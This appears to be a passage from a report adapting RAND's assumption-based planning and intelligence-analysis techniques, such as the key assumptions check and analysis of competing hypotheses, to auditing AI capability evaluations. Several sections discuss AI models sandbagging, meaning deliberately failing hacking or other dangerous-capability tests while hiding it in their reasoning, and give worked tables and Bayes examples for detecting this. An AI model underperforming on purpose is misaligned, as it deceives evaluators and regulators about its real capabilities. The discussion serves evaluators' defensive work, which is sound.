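An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Dewar and colleagues insist that planners ask what could happen, not what will. The Army, for example, had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which no one would have ranked as the most likely cause.

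RAND collected plausible events for Army 21 by surveying experts in three rounds and circulating everyone's answers after the first. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on assignment there. The organizers asked them to imagine waking up after 30 years of sleep and having to guess what the Army was now for. Before guessing, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, and having no news from the intervening years kept them from simply extending current trends.

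The team then compared these changes with the 23 assumptions and picked out four that seemed vulnerable. One was that long-range weapons would be effective, which the experts had questioned by asking about breakthroughs in weapons technology. Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for this comparison. The most important step of the method therefore depended on the judgment of a small group, mostly from one institution.

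Assumption-based planning needs people who know the organization well to identify its assumptions, but outsiders may be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail. In an evaluation, the developer's staff would explain how they reached the verdict, and other people would challenge it.

### Signposts, shaping and hedging

Dewar and colleagues define signposts as events or thresholds that clearly indicate "the changing vulnerability of an assumption". A signpost has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. For the long-range weapons, the signposts included demonstrations of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. Such demonstrations would be fairly clear, and the Army knew roughly how long it takes to turn one into a working system. But the weapons might fail without warning during a war.

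Political signposts were harder to define. Another of the four assumptions was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations sent troops to a conflict instead, it might be taking over that role, or the deployment might be an isolated case. Participants in an Army workshop could not think of any one event that would settle the matter, so somebody would have to weigh events as they accumulated.

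Shaping and hedging actions are both taken in the current planning cycle. A shaping action is "intended to control the vulnerability of an important assumption". For the weapons, the workshop recommended research on how to defeat them and how to overcome those defenses. A hedging action prepares the organization "for the failure of one of its important assumptions". Dewar gives the example of a couple who plan to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's is a hedging action.

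To find hedges, planners imagine in some detail a world in which the assumption has already failed, and make a new plan for it. The workshop imagined a world policed by the United Nations, in which the US Army had lost most of its overseas role. Participants redesigned the Army around a combat force of only three to five divisions, with large reserves for domestic work and part of the active force to train them. They then worked backward to what the Army should do now. Finding hedges is the most laborious part of the method, and Dewar and colleagues suggest that more than about six such worlds become unwieldy.

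An organization cannot do everything at once. It can delay an action if a signpost will give enough warning, or if it could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise it should consider acting now. A developer that runs a model on its own computers might be able to wait if it can tighten safeguards within days. If it lets people download the model, it cannot recall the copies, so any hedge that changes the model has to come before release.

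The steps are fairly easy to apply to evaluations. For example, a developer might plan to release a model with light safeguards because the model failed a set of hacking tasks.

| Step | Example from an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Identify load-bearing assumptions | The testers' scaffold is about as good as any that attackers will have |
| Find the vulnerable ones | Outsiders could plausibly build a much better scaffold within six months |
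| Define signposts | A public scaffold beats the testers' score on the same tasks by an amount fixed in advance |
| Define shaping actions | The developer limits access to the features that make better scaffolds possible |
| Define hedging actions | The developer prepares stronger safeguards before any model reaches the threshold |

A signpost of this kind can give strong evidence only that an assumption has failed. If outsiders raised a model's score on a hacking test as much as the Strands Agents developers did on ARC-AGI-3, that would be a clear warning. But attackers have no reason to publish their scaffolds, so the lack of a better public scaffold would be only weak evidence that none exists. A signpost should be hard to fake, so low scores on later tests are also weak evidence of low capability if the model might be sandbagging.

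### A plan is not a verdict

Dewar and colleagues designed the method to make plans more robust, while a verdict is a judgment about what is true. This difference matters most in the second step. A plan's assumptions usually fail because the world changes, so planners look for events that could make them fail. The assumptions behind a verdict may be false from the start. If testers used a poor scaffold, the elicitation assumption is already false, and a search for future events could miss the problem. An auditor therefore has to ask both whether each assumption is true today and what could make it false later. The key assumptions check, a related technique from intelligence analysis, starts from a judgment instead of a plan.

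Shaping actions are also of more limited use to a developer. The Army could spend money to keep its weapons effective, which would make its assumption more likely to hold. A developer can do the same for some assumptions, for instance by guarding a model against theft. But better testing only makes the developer less likely to be wrong about how capable a model is, without making the model less capable.

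Assumption-based planning also does not estimate the probability that a plan will succeed or that a verdict is right. Dewar writes that a plan's likelihood of success "does not drive" the method. An assumption with a 1% chance of failing and one with a 40% chance may both count as vulnerable, because both failures are plausible. Dewar and colleagues suggest multiplying importance by probability when a list of assumptions is too long, but they prefer that planners keep the whole list.

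This reluctance to use probabilities is reasonable because RAND developed the method for what Davis (2012), in a review of RAND's work on planning, calls deep uncertainty, where people do not know the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. An invented probability would add little. Some related RAND methods do use subjective probabilities, however, and a developer often can't avoid them. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if an assumption failed. It is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 5%, and the developer can't determine whether it is from knowing only that failure is plausible.

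Dewar and colleagues also simplify the analysis by recommending that planners consider each assumption's failure separately, except where a particular combination clearly has special effects. Otherwise, M vulnerable assumptions would give planners 2^M − 1 combinations of one or more failures to consider, or 15 for the four in Army 21 and 1,023 for ten. This simplification is riskier for evaluations than for plans. Auditors would have to make the exception often, because two failures together can matter far more than either alone, as in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, and because some assumptions could fail for the same reason.

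Dewar and colleagues also want the organization's leaders to make or approve any decision to drop an important assumption from the list. This is reasonable in an army, whose commanders are responsible for the plan, but less so when regulators and the public rely on a verdict and the developer's managers want to release the model. Those managers could remove the assumptions that are hardest to defend.

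Despite these differences, the method is useful for deciding what to do after a verdict. OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity. This hedge makes the safeguards at that level depend less on the test result. If the developer would use the same safeguards either way, a test error would not change that part of the plan.

Davis argues that hedging of this kind should be a normal part of analysis. Analysts often show a policymaker their main assumptions, wait for the policymaker to accept them, and then present results. Davis considers this inadequate even when the policymaker has good reason to accept them, because the conclusions should also include ways to guard against being wrong. The same objection applies to rules that require developers only to publish their assumptions. A regulator could read that a verdict depends on nobody finding a better scaffold,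 agree that this seems likely, and have no plan for when somebody finds one.

### How well it has worked

Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over time cannot do so either unless there is "a competing parallel plan". They propose a more general test, whether planners find the method useful, and say that assumption-based planning passes it. By 1993, planners had used it for Army doctrine and personnel, and other parts of the Army were considering it.

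Planners are good judges of whether a method helped them see their plan more clearly, but much worse judges of whether it improved the plan, because they do not see what they would have done without it. The software developers in METR's trial had the same difficulty when they judged that AI had sped up their work, though it had slowed them down.

The 1993 report includes one application that failed. RAND tried the method on an early version of the Army's modernization plan, which ranked everything the Army might want to buy without regard to cost. The assumptions the team found were too general to be useful, because the planners had not yet had to make trade-offs. Dewar and colleagues concluded that the method works only on plans that reflect hard choices. An auditor would probably have the same trouble with a safety framework in which the developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, and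 would learn more from one that commits the developer to specific safeguards at a specific threshold.

According to Dewar, by 2002 all four of the largest US military services had applied the method to their planning, as had at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. Many of these applications were confidential, so outsiders cannot check how they went. Dewar concedes that the number of surprises the method has prevented is difficult to measure, and offers two cases as indirect evidence.

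In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before that work was finished, and Dewar writes that the company was neither fully prepared nor entirely surprised. The other case is the assumption about long-range weapons, which became more secure after the Army changed its doctrine to stress keeping its lead in them.

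Dewar counts both cases in the method's favor, although the assumption failed in one and held in the other. This is consistent with the method, which identifies plausible failures without predicting them. But it also means that almost no outcome for a listed assumption could count against the method. Unlisted assumptions that turned out to be wrong would be more informative, and Dewar reports none. Army 21's horizon of 25 to 30 years has now passed, so somebody could look for them.

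Some of the most impressive examples in the 1993 report come from Royal Dutch/Shell. Its planners imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold Europe cheap gas, and they identified Mikhail Gorbachev in advance as a possible leader of such a change. Shell also avoided buying other oil companies at high prices, and after oil prices fell it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. These examples are evidence for scenario planning, which the last step of RAND's method resembles, but Shell was using its own approach, and people selected these successes afterward.

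Later work mostly shows that people kept using or recommending the method. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* applied it in the 1990s to the Army's concept for operations in the early 21st century and includes a 60-page appendix of assumptions and comments. In 2001, Echevarria criticized several assumptions behind a concept for rapid, decisive military operations. One was that a country could use all its forms of power in a single quick operation, even though blockades and sanctions usually take a long time. Echevarria suggested adapting RAND's method to catch such errors. Davis calls the method "well-honed and frequently used" but cites Dewar's textbook for this, which is not an independent evaluation.

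RAND came closer to studying the method's effects in a project on terrorism. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (2008), Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues used two sets of workshops to examine whether the method could help groups with strongly opposed views debate US strategy more systematically. RAND's abstract does not include a result or mention a comparison group. Even a clear success would have shown only that the method makes debate more systematic, but not that it leads people to the right conclusions.

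Neither the 1993 report, Dewar's account of how the method fared, nor Davis's discussion of it describes a controlled test, in which some planners would use the method and similar planners would spend the same time on the same plan without it. The case for the method therefore consists of sound reasoning, a long history of use and anecdotes from its developers. That is enough to justify trying it on evaluations, since doing so takes modest effort, but not to justify more confidence in a verdict because the evaluators used it.

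Evaluators could run such a test much faster than the Army could, because elicitation improves within months and they would not have to wait decades to learn which assumptions had failed. They could give the same evaluation report to two groups of auditors, ask only one to follow the five steps, and later count how many of the failed assumptions each group had listed. They would also have to count the listed assumptions that held, since a group could catch every failure by listing everything it could think of.

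## Intelligence analysis techniques and reviews of their use

Intelligence analysts judge a foreign government's capabilities from incomplete evidence that the government may have tried to distort. Evaluators face a similar problem if a model might be sandbagging. To guard against their own mistakes, analysts use structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures meant to make their reasoning explicit and open to challenge. These techniques start from a judgment, so they suit an evaluation's verdict better than RAND's planning method does.

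Several intelligence analysis techniques go back to Richards Heuer's work at the CIA. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republished articles that Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986. Heuer argued that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they find some. They easily overlook that the same evidence fits other answers equally well. US intelligence agencies made this mistake about Iraq in 2002.

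### One assumption about tanker trucks

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, stating with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. They estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and judged that Iraq had restarted production. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had made any more.

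A presidential commission looked into the failure. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces the conclusion about production mainly to satellite pictures of a distinctive type of tanker truck. The analysts' reasoning had four steps:

1. The trucks were present at suspected weapons sites.
2. Their presence meant that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
3. There were so many shipments that Iraqi forces must already have the weapons.
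4. Iraq must therefore have restarted production within the past year.

The conclusion depended on the second step, which was an assumption. It was plausible because Iraq had used such trucks for chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War, but the trucks could also have been there to supply water or put out fires. When imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites after the 2003 war, they concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and logistics. The original analysts had also treated each step as settled before moving to the next, so their final conclusion sounded much more certain than the evidence justified.

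Before the 2003 Iraq war, U.S. analysts believed that truck activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased from March 2002. They assumed, without noticing it, that the whole increase was real. The United States had begun photographing the sites more often that same month, so some of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures. Evaluators can make the same error when a score rises after a change of scaffold and they credit the whole gain to the model.

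The WMD Commission found it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had hidden weapons programs before, but faulted them for letting that hypothesis become a presumption. When Iraq said that some aluminum tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story for a nuclear program, even though the tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. Because analysts treated denials as further proof of deception, almost nothing could have changed their minds.

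Confidence in one judgment also raised confidence in another. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubts, but reports of a hidden biological program helped persuade them. Nearly all the information about that program's supposed mobile factories came from a single source, who had made it up.

U.S. intelligence agencies already had formal ways to challenge assumptions, but according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report, they did not use them because the presumption that Iraq had active weapons of mass destruction programs was so strong. The Toledo Blade (2004) reported that John McLaughlin, who was about to become acting CIA director, responded by promising "devil's advocate" reviews of all future national estimates. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) later set out 12 structured techniques for analysts.

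### Checking the key assumptions

The key assumptions check is the technique closest to an assumption audit. *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide, defines a key assumption as something that analysts have accepted as true and base their assessment on, often without realizing it. To run the check, analysts write down their current judgment where everyone can see it and list everything that must be true for it to hold, stated or not. Then they ask why each item must be true and when it might not be, and keep only the items that the judgment cannot hold without.

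The guide recommends doing this at the start of a project, or when a group has worked on a subject so long that its members may all think alike. In an evaluation, doing it early also leaves testers time to change the test.

This kind of check could expose an unstated uplift baseline. If a developer judges that a model gives novices little extra help, writing down what must be true for that to hold might reveal that the control group had an older chatbot, while the threshold refers to a world without one.

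The wording of a question can also hide an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a question with the answer built in. An evaluator who asks how far a model falls short of a threshold has likewise assumed that it does.

A useful check of assumptions does more than list them. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a July 2014 CIA assessment in which analysts tested four assumptions behind a widely held view. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted missing information, considered what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, recorded dissenting views, and judged how much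 the conclusion depended on that assumption. This would be a good format for a developer to copy because it separates how likely an assumption is to fail from how much its failure would matter.

### Competing explanations for a failed test

When a model fails a test, evaluators may conclude that it lacks the ability without seriously considering other explanations. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a technique for comparing several explanations at once. It has eight steps:

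1. List the possible explanations, with help from people who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence for and against them, including assumptions and anything that is missing but ought to be there.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
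5. Compare the explanations by trying to reject them.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future observations would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

The third step depends on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, meaning how well a piece of evidence distinguishes one explanation from another. For example, a high temperature is strong evidence that a patient is ill but weak evidence about which illness they have.

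Suppose a model has failed all ten tasks in a hacking test. In the table below, which uses invented evidence, a plus marks evidence that fits an explanation and a minus marks evidence against it.

| Evidence | Inability | Weak elicitation | Sandbagging | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails all ten tasks | + | + | + | + |
| Its written reasoning never mentions holding back | + | + | + | + |
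| A human expert solves all ten in the same environment | + | + | + | − |
| A tenfold token budget and a second scaffold make no difference | + | − | + | + |
| Training on one correct demonstration does not help | + | + | − | + |

The first row, the test result itself, does not help distinguish the explanations. The second helps very little, since a sandbagging model might well avoid saying so. Each of the other three rows is evidence against one alternative to inability. Without the last row, the table would give no reason to prefer inability to sandbagging.

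Inability has no minuses, so it is the leading explanation. But Heuer treats the number of minuses as only a rough guide and tells analysts to re-examine the decisive evidence. All three decisive rows have weaknesses. The expert used a keyboard, so the software that passes the model's commands to the computer could be faulty even if the tasks are solvable. The second scaffold may have been as poor as the first. The last row relies on Taylor and colleagues' result for models trained to underperform, which might not apply to this model.

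Heuer also suggests replacing the signs with probabilities, by asking how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. Evaluators can then update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. For inability and sandbagging, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model is unable ÷ chance of the evidence if it is sandbagging)

Suppose that before considering the last row, the evaluators think inability is four times as likely as sandbagging, and that these are the only two explanations. They also think the demonstration would fail to help 90% of the time if the model were unable and 30% of the time if it were sandbagging. When the demonstration fails to help, the odds of inability rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and the probability of sandbagging falls from 20% to about 8%. If they trust the demonstration less and use 60% instead of 30%, the odds rise only to 6:1 and the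 probability of sandbagging is about 14%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a minus sign doesn't record how strongly the result counts against sandbagging.

Counting minuses can also give too much weight to similar evidence. If the evaluators tried three similar scaffolds and gave each its own row, the weak elicitation hypothesis would get three minuses for nearly the same evidence.

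Heuer warns analysts not to reject the possibility of deception merely because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave none. This is good advice for evaluators thinking about sandbagging, but the Iraq analysts took it too far. An evaluator who explains every low score as sandbagging and every clean transcript as concealment has a theory that no test could refute. One safeguard is to write down before testing which results would count against sandbagging.

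### Premortems, devil's advocates and indicators

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. McChrystal Group's *Asking What If and Five Other Lessons in Red Teaming*, written by a former intelligence leader in US special operations, has the team do this before a mission. A developer could ask staff before a release to imagine that, a year later, somebody has used the model in an attack that evaluators had judged infeasible. Each person would write down how it happened.

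This exercise would be particularly good at exposing assumptions about the threat actor. One participant might describe a trained biologist who needed help with one step, when the developer had tested only novices. Another might describe an attacker who combined two models. People in a premortem start with the bad outcome and work backward, so they can find assumptions that were never listed, whereas RAND's planners imagine that an assumption already on their list has failed.

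McChrystal Group's evidence for premortems is personal experience. It says the question "What if?" has many times been the only reason elite military units avoided catastrophe.

In devil's advocacy, one person or team is assigned to argue against a strongly held view. The advocate states the main judgment and the evidence for it, picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, and builds the best case for another conclusion. In an evaluation, an advocate could challenge proxy validity by looking for a way to carry out an attack without the skill that the proxy task measures.

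A related technique, called Team A/Team B, has two groups each develop a rival view in full. Artner and colleagues describe one CIA assessment that used it well but did not tell readers whether the analysts really disagreed or were playing roles. This matters to anyone relying on a published evaluation, because an evaluator's belief that the model is dangerous is itself evidence about the model, while an assigned advocate's case is only as good as its arguments.

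Indicators are observable events that analysts choose in advance and review at regular intervals. They resemble RAND's signposts, although analysts also use them to see which of several possible futures is becoming more likely. They could expose the assumption that a verdict is still valid months after the test. For example, a developer that thinks novices cannot turn a model's advice into laboratory work might reopen its verdict if 20% of the AI group completed the core workflow in a repeat of Active Site's trial. "Novices are becoming more capable" would be too vague an indicator. Artner and colleagues found some indicators in intelligence products that were also too vague and would have been hard to detect or measure. Artner and colleagues also point out that analysts base indicators on past cases, so a new kind of attack might not trigger any.

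### RAND's review of intelligence products

The early case for these techniques was mostly that they seemed sensible. Heuer and Pherson, who wrote a textbook on them, argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a known flaw in human thinking and appears to correct it. For RAND, Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence products and noted which showed signs of using a structured technique.

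| Sample | Products | Used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency products on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

That makes 18 of the 63, or 29%, about a decade after the Iraq inquiries. The true figure could be higher, because analysts might have checked their assumptions early on without mentioning it. Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, nearly all of which described their research design.

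Artner and colleagues judged that the products that used techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, separated assumptions from conclusions more clearly, and argued more logically. Most of the others predicted a single outcome in which current trends continued. Many of the National Intelligence Council's products listed key assumptions at the start but did not discuss what else might be true, so listing assumptions did not by itself lead analysts to consider alternatives. One Council memo depended on a crucial assumption that Artner and colleagues thought was open to challenge.

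Part of the advantage comes from the techniques themselves. Ten of the 18 products used alternative scenarios, and a paper containing several scenarios will almost inevitably cover more outcomes than a paper with one forecast. But none of the papers without a technique contained comparable alternative hypotheses, although analysts could have included them. The techniques seem to have prompted analysts to include alternatives that they otherwise tended to leave out.

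The review cannot show that the techniques made analysts more accurate, because Artner and colleagues did not compare the predictions with what happened. They explain that a reviewer would need to know the right answer, and that a simple accuracy score would favor analysts who took on easy questions. Even if the 18 products had been more accurate, that might have been because better analysts, or those with more time, chose to use techniques. The reviewers also knew which products analysts had used a technique to produce when they judged the products' quality.

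The results are also hard to apply to AI evaluations because the review has no direct evidence on the type of question that most verdicts address. Artner and colleagues distinguish mysteries, which are about events that have not happened yet, from puzzles, which are factual questions that enough evidence could answer. Whether a model can carry out an attack today is a puzzle, as was whether Iraq had chemical weapons, but every product in their sample that used a technique was mainly about a mystery. They suggest that an assumptions check could make reasoning about puzzles more transparent, but only one of the CIA assessments was built around such a check, and none of the 18 products openly used the analysis of competing hypotheses.

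Artner and colleagues called their RAND study a pilot and recommended much larger reviews, but the intelligence community did not fund a continuation. They suggested, among other things, studying puzzles whose answers came out later, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a country eventually used in battle. This design would suit judgments about what AI models can do, since outsiders often show within months what a model could do all along.

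### Which techniques have support

Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, used three methods. The first was a survey of 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency, with follow-up interviews of 15. Coulthart says a 2004 law had required analysts to use structured techniques, but one in three said they never did.

Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had more training in them or thought them valuable. Coulthart found no statistically significant link between time pressure and use. This is surprising, because almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. Lack of time may be partly an excuse, though a survey of 80 people could easily miss a modest effect. The survey doesn't show whether the techniques work, or whether training causes analysts to use them, since analysts who already like structured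 methods may also seek out the training.

Coulthart then reviewed research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. The review found moderate to strong evidence for three: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Even a systematic review is limited by the quality of the research it combines. Artner and colleagues found that the few relevant studies were old, gave mixed results and did not fully reproduce analysts' working conditions.

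The key assumptions check, the technique that most resembles an assumption audit, is not among the three. It has less support here than some of the others, but this does not show that it fails, since researchers may simply have studied it less.

Coulthart's more detailed findings suggest changes to the standard procedures. Groups were less creative when they met face to face, so evaluators should probably each list assumptions alone before discussing them. Weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which favors the version of Heuer's table that uses probabilities over the one that counts minuses. Coulthart tested both findings in an experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence, and the results agreed with the review. An experiment can show cause and effect, which a survey cannot, but with 21 people, one or two unusual participants could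 change the result.

The review also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, but the evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed. Coulthart's evidence favors the technique, while Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view. Part of the explanation may be that real disagreement helps in cases where role-played disagreement does not. If so, a developer would do better to find an evaluator who doubts the verdict than to assign someone to argue against it.

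*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, makes the more basic criticism that Heuer and Pherson blame failures on bias and emotion, and offer mental tricks instead of standards for deciding when a conclusion is justified. This is somewhat unfair to the analysis of competing hypotheses, because diagnosticity is a standard for judging evidence and would apply even to someone with no biases. The criticism is stronger against the key assumptions check, in which analysts learn to ask why an assumption must be true, but not how good the answer has to be. An evaluator could follow every step, write a weak reason beside each assumption, and leave the verdict unchanged.

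Such an evaluator might also become more certain. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells its analysts that the more techniques they use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments. It presents this as a benefit, but extra confidence is useful only if accuracy increases at least as much.

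## Controlled experiments on the techniques

Intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques largely because they believed the techniques might help and could do no harm. Researchers have tested this by teaching a technique to some people, letting others work as they like, and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments test the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), Heuer's method of marking each piece of evidence for or against several explanations. So far they provide little evidence that ACH makes people more accurate, and some evidence that it can make them less accurate.

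### Small early tests

In 1999 Folker found that ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another, according to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). Both problems had fewer than 20 pieces of evidence, so Cheikes and colleagues set a harder one. They asked 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible causes were a crew member ramming the gunpowder in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and a bomb planted by the gun's captain. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and gave their confidence in each explanation after every round.

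Half the participants, chosen at random, filled in an ACH table as they read. The others filled one in only at the end, for comparison. Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, by correlating participants' confidence in an explanation with how strongly they rated the next round of evidence in its favor. A higher correlation means more bias.

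| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience as analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Only the difference among the inexperienced participants is statistically significant. It comes from seven people with ACH and five without, and the test counted each person's nine correlated ratings as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the result. ACH had no measurable effect on the experienced analysts, for whom it was designed. The experiment also could not show whether ACH made anyone more accurate, because nobody has established what caused the explosion. A journal published the study in 2008 with Lehner as first author.

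In a 2019 experiment, Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to British analysts and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a known answer so that they could measure accuracy. The analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average, had to judge which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

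Half the analysts, again chosen at random, had just completed a course in ACH and followed its eight steps. The others used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterward. The table shows how far the answers were from the correct probabilities. The rows for equal probabilities and population shares were calculated from the figures in the problem and involve no analysts.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error (percentage points) |
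|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts without ACH | 21 |
| All analysts, each one's answers adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' adjusted answers | 9 |

The ACH group did worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points better to 11 points worse. An analyst picked at random from the ACH group had a 62% chance of being less accurate than one picked from the other group. The result makes a large benefit on this kind of problem very unlikely, but it doesn't establish that ACH does harm. ACH also didn't help analysts rank the four tribes in the right order, which is closer to what its supporters say it is for.

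Both groups did badly. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. An analyst who ignored all 12 traits and copied the population shares would have easily beaten the typical participant.

ACH did make analysts much better at judging how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared the analysts' ratings of usefulness with a mathematical measure, and the average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. But within the ACH group, analysts whose ratings matched the measure well were no more accurate about the tribe than those whose ratings matched it badly, so the better raters seem to have recognized good evidence but failed to use it.

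The scoring rule is a likely cause. In the version that agencies teach, analysts rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 to 2, and add up only the negative ratings. Suppose one explanation is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher, with a score of −1 against −2, although four items strongly support the first and only one weakly supports the second.

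ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any evidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) re-examined the same experiment and found that the ACH group was less likely to use the population shares. Their evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. Because they studied the same 50 people, their paper adds detail to the result but does not independently confirm it.

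### Messier evidence

Supporters of ACH could object that real analysts never receive such tidy numbers, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect, participants received a background check that labelled one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and evidence from two informants with NATO-style reliability grades.

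This problem has no correct answer, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's judgments were consistent. Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, and the researchers could use these to calculate what each person should have concluded. The six cases also formed three pairs, with the evidence for the two answers swapped within each pair.

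ACH gave no advantage on any measure. Both groups favored the answer that their own numbers implied about 65% of the time, and both were much too cautious. People's answers to mirror-image cases differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 points without it, a small difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Participants in the ACH group also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. Claims of a kind they had rated no better than a coin toss still moved their scores about a third as much as claims they considered certain.

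Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. After using it, participants' judgments were less consistent and the group's average judgments were less accurate. They also treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

These results conflict with Coulthart's review, which rated the support for ACH as moderate to strong. Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group, and almost never measured accuracy. Their argument is stronger, although much of the newer evidence comes from the same few researchers, who were already critics of ACH.

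Their experiments also don't test part of what ACH is supposed to do. Participants received a complete list of two, three or four explanations. In real work, someone has to think of the explanations first, and the American agencies' worst error about Iraq's tanker trucks was failing to take an innocent explanation seriously. ACH might help with that even if its scoring rule is poor, but the experiments provide no evidence either way.

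### Opposite biases and added noise

In a 2018 article, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued that these failures have more general causes. Biases come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, but a technique usually pushes in only one direction. Someone who is already too cautious will become more so after an exercise meant to reduce overconfidence. This could happen to intelligence analysts, because Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. In an AI evaluation, a technique that makes testers more suspicious of low scores would help those who trust such scores too readily but mislead those who already suspect sandbagging too often.

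Chang and colleagues also accuse agencies of "noise neglect". Noise is random variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Each step in a written procedure requires a new judgment, which people may make differently, so the procedure may add noise even though its supporters expect it to reduce noise. Mandel and colleagues show how this could happen in ACH, and the following example adapts theirs. Suppose three evaluators agree that five results count mildly against inability as the explanation for a failed test, and that three results count more strongly against sandbagging. All of them give inability five ratings of −1, for a score of −5. One evaluator uses −2 freely and scores sandbagging at −6, so inability wins. Another uses −2 for only two of the three results, which produces a tie at −5. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases and scores sandbagging at −3, so sandbagging wins.

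Defenders reply that accuracy is only one aim of the techniques. Gustafson writes in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they force analysts to "articulate reasoning, challenge assumptions, and examine alternative explanations systematically". On this view, a table of ratings is valuable because a reviewer can see where two analysts disagree. In the example above, a reviewer who compared the three tables would find that the dispute was about when to use −2, which the conclusions alone would not have shown.

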